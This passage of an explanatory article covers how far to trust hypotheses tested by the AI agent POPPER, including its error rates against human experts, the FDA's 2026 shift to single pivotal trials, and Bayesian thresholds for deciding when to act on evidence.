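Huang and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal:

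| Test | P-value | Product of e-values |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the relevant proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Activity of the genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Common genetic variants that affect the gene's activity | none obtained | not reported |
| Rare variants of the gene and immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The final product implies that POPPER treated the failed third test like a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence. The fourth test then raised the product well above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

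On three sets of hypotheses, POPPER's false-positive rate was between 8% and 10%, and its power was between 58% and 64%. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, had false-positive rates of 17% to 31% on the same problems. POPPER's results also depended on the AI model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set.

Nine biologists and statisticians who tried some of the same problems had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, although the comparison was too small to detect modest differences. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast.

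These results correspond to a likelihood ratio of 6 or 7, so acceptance by POPPER would raise a prior of 10% to between 41% and 44%. That is less than the 64% from one careful experiment, mainly because the researchers allowed a 10% false-positive rate rather than 5%. A lower limit would give stronger evidence, but it would also make POPPER miss more true hypotheses or require more tests.

POPPER's error rates are also likely to be higher for false hypotheses tested on unshuffled data. Huang and colleagues created their false hypotheses by shuffling the data, which destroys any real pattern, including misleading ones. In unshuffled data, for example, two genes may be active in the same cells although neither regulates the other. POPPER's method limits errors due to chance, but it cannot correct a test that would give the wrong answer every time. Huang and colleagues also ran POPPER only on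 existing data sets, although the same method could combine the results of new laboratory experiments.

### Why drug regulators asked for two trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally wanted two successful clinical trials before it approved a drug. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, and about a 0.06% chance of showing one in both of two independent trials.

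In February 2026 the FDA announced that one trial would be its new default for approving drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior officials at the agency, argued that the case for two trials was strongest when scientists knew little about how drugs worked. Now a company can often show that a drug reaches its target and has the expected effects in the body. In effect, they argued that the prior is higher than it used to be, so a drug needs less evidence from trials. They also put the cost of one such trial at $30 million to $150 million.

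Under the new default, the company needs both one positive trial and confirmatory evidence, such as successful trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Prasad and Makary add that the FDA may still require a second trial if, for example, it is unclear how the drug works or the first trial measured only a substitute for what matters to patients.

The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is smaller than it sounds, because US law has allowed approval on this basis since 1997. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies behind a new drug's approval was one. Kaplan is concerned that the evidence for safety and effectiveness has become weaker. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were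 also concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

The FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), warns that the usual significance threshold may not be strict enough for a single trial if the drug had a low probability of working beforehand, for instance because scientists don't understand the disease or the drug well. It also says that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones, which may share a flaw. A company with an AI-generated hypothesis faces the same two problems.

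Public comment on the draft closed on 22 September 2026, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The European Medicines Agency also accepts single trials, but only if the results are "exceptionally compelling". Its leaders have argued against making one trial a rigid default.

The FDA's willingness to accept one trial does not justify relying on one positive laboratory experiment, because such a trial is much stronger evidence. The trial tests the drug in patients, usually has a comparison group and follows an analysis plan fixed in advance. The drug has also normally been through earlier tests in people.

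### How much certainty the decision needs

The probability that a hypothesis is true does not by itself settle whether to act on it. Let $L_F$ be the harm of acting on a false hypothesis and $L_T$ the harm of discarding a true one. Acting is the better choice on average if the probability is above

$$\frac{L_F}{L_F + L_T}$$

The company should continue at any probability above 10% if missing a useful drug would be nine times as harmful as pursuing a useless one, but should wait until the probability is above 90% if the reverse is true. After a careful positive test, a hypothesis with a 10% prior has a 64% probability of being true, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

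The harm of acting on a false result usually grows as development continues. Early on, the company might waste a few weeks and some cells on another assay. Later, it could spend many millions of dollars on a trial, and patients could suffer side effects from a useless drug or miss a better treatment. So 64% can be enough to justify the next experiment but not a large trial.

Discarding a hypothesis also requires evidence. Suppose the drug hypothesis has a prior of 30% and a test is negative. If the test had 80% power, the probability falls to 8%, so a company with a threshold of 10% should stop. If it had 20% power, the probability falls only to 27%, and the company should continue. A laboratory that runs small experiments on a long list of AI-generated hypotheses and drops each one after its first negative result will discard most of the true ones.

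The FDA makes a similar trade-off when it decides how much evidence to require. For life-threatening diseases without a good treatment, it may accept more uncertainty, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug would do so much harm. It has less reason to accept that uncertainty for a common, mild disease that doctors can already treat.
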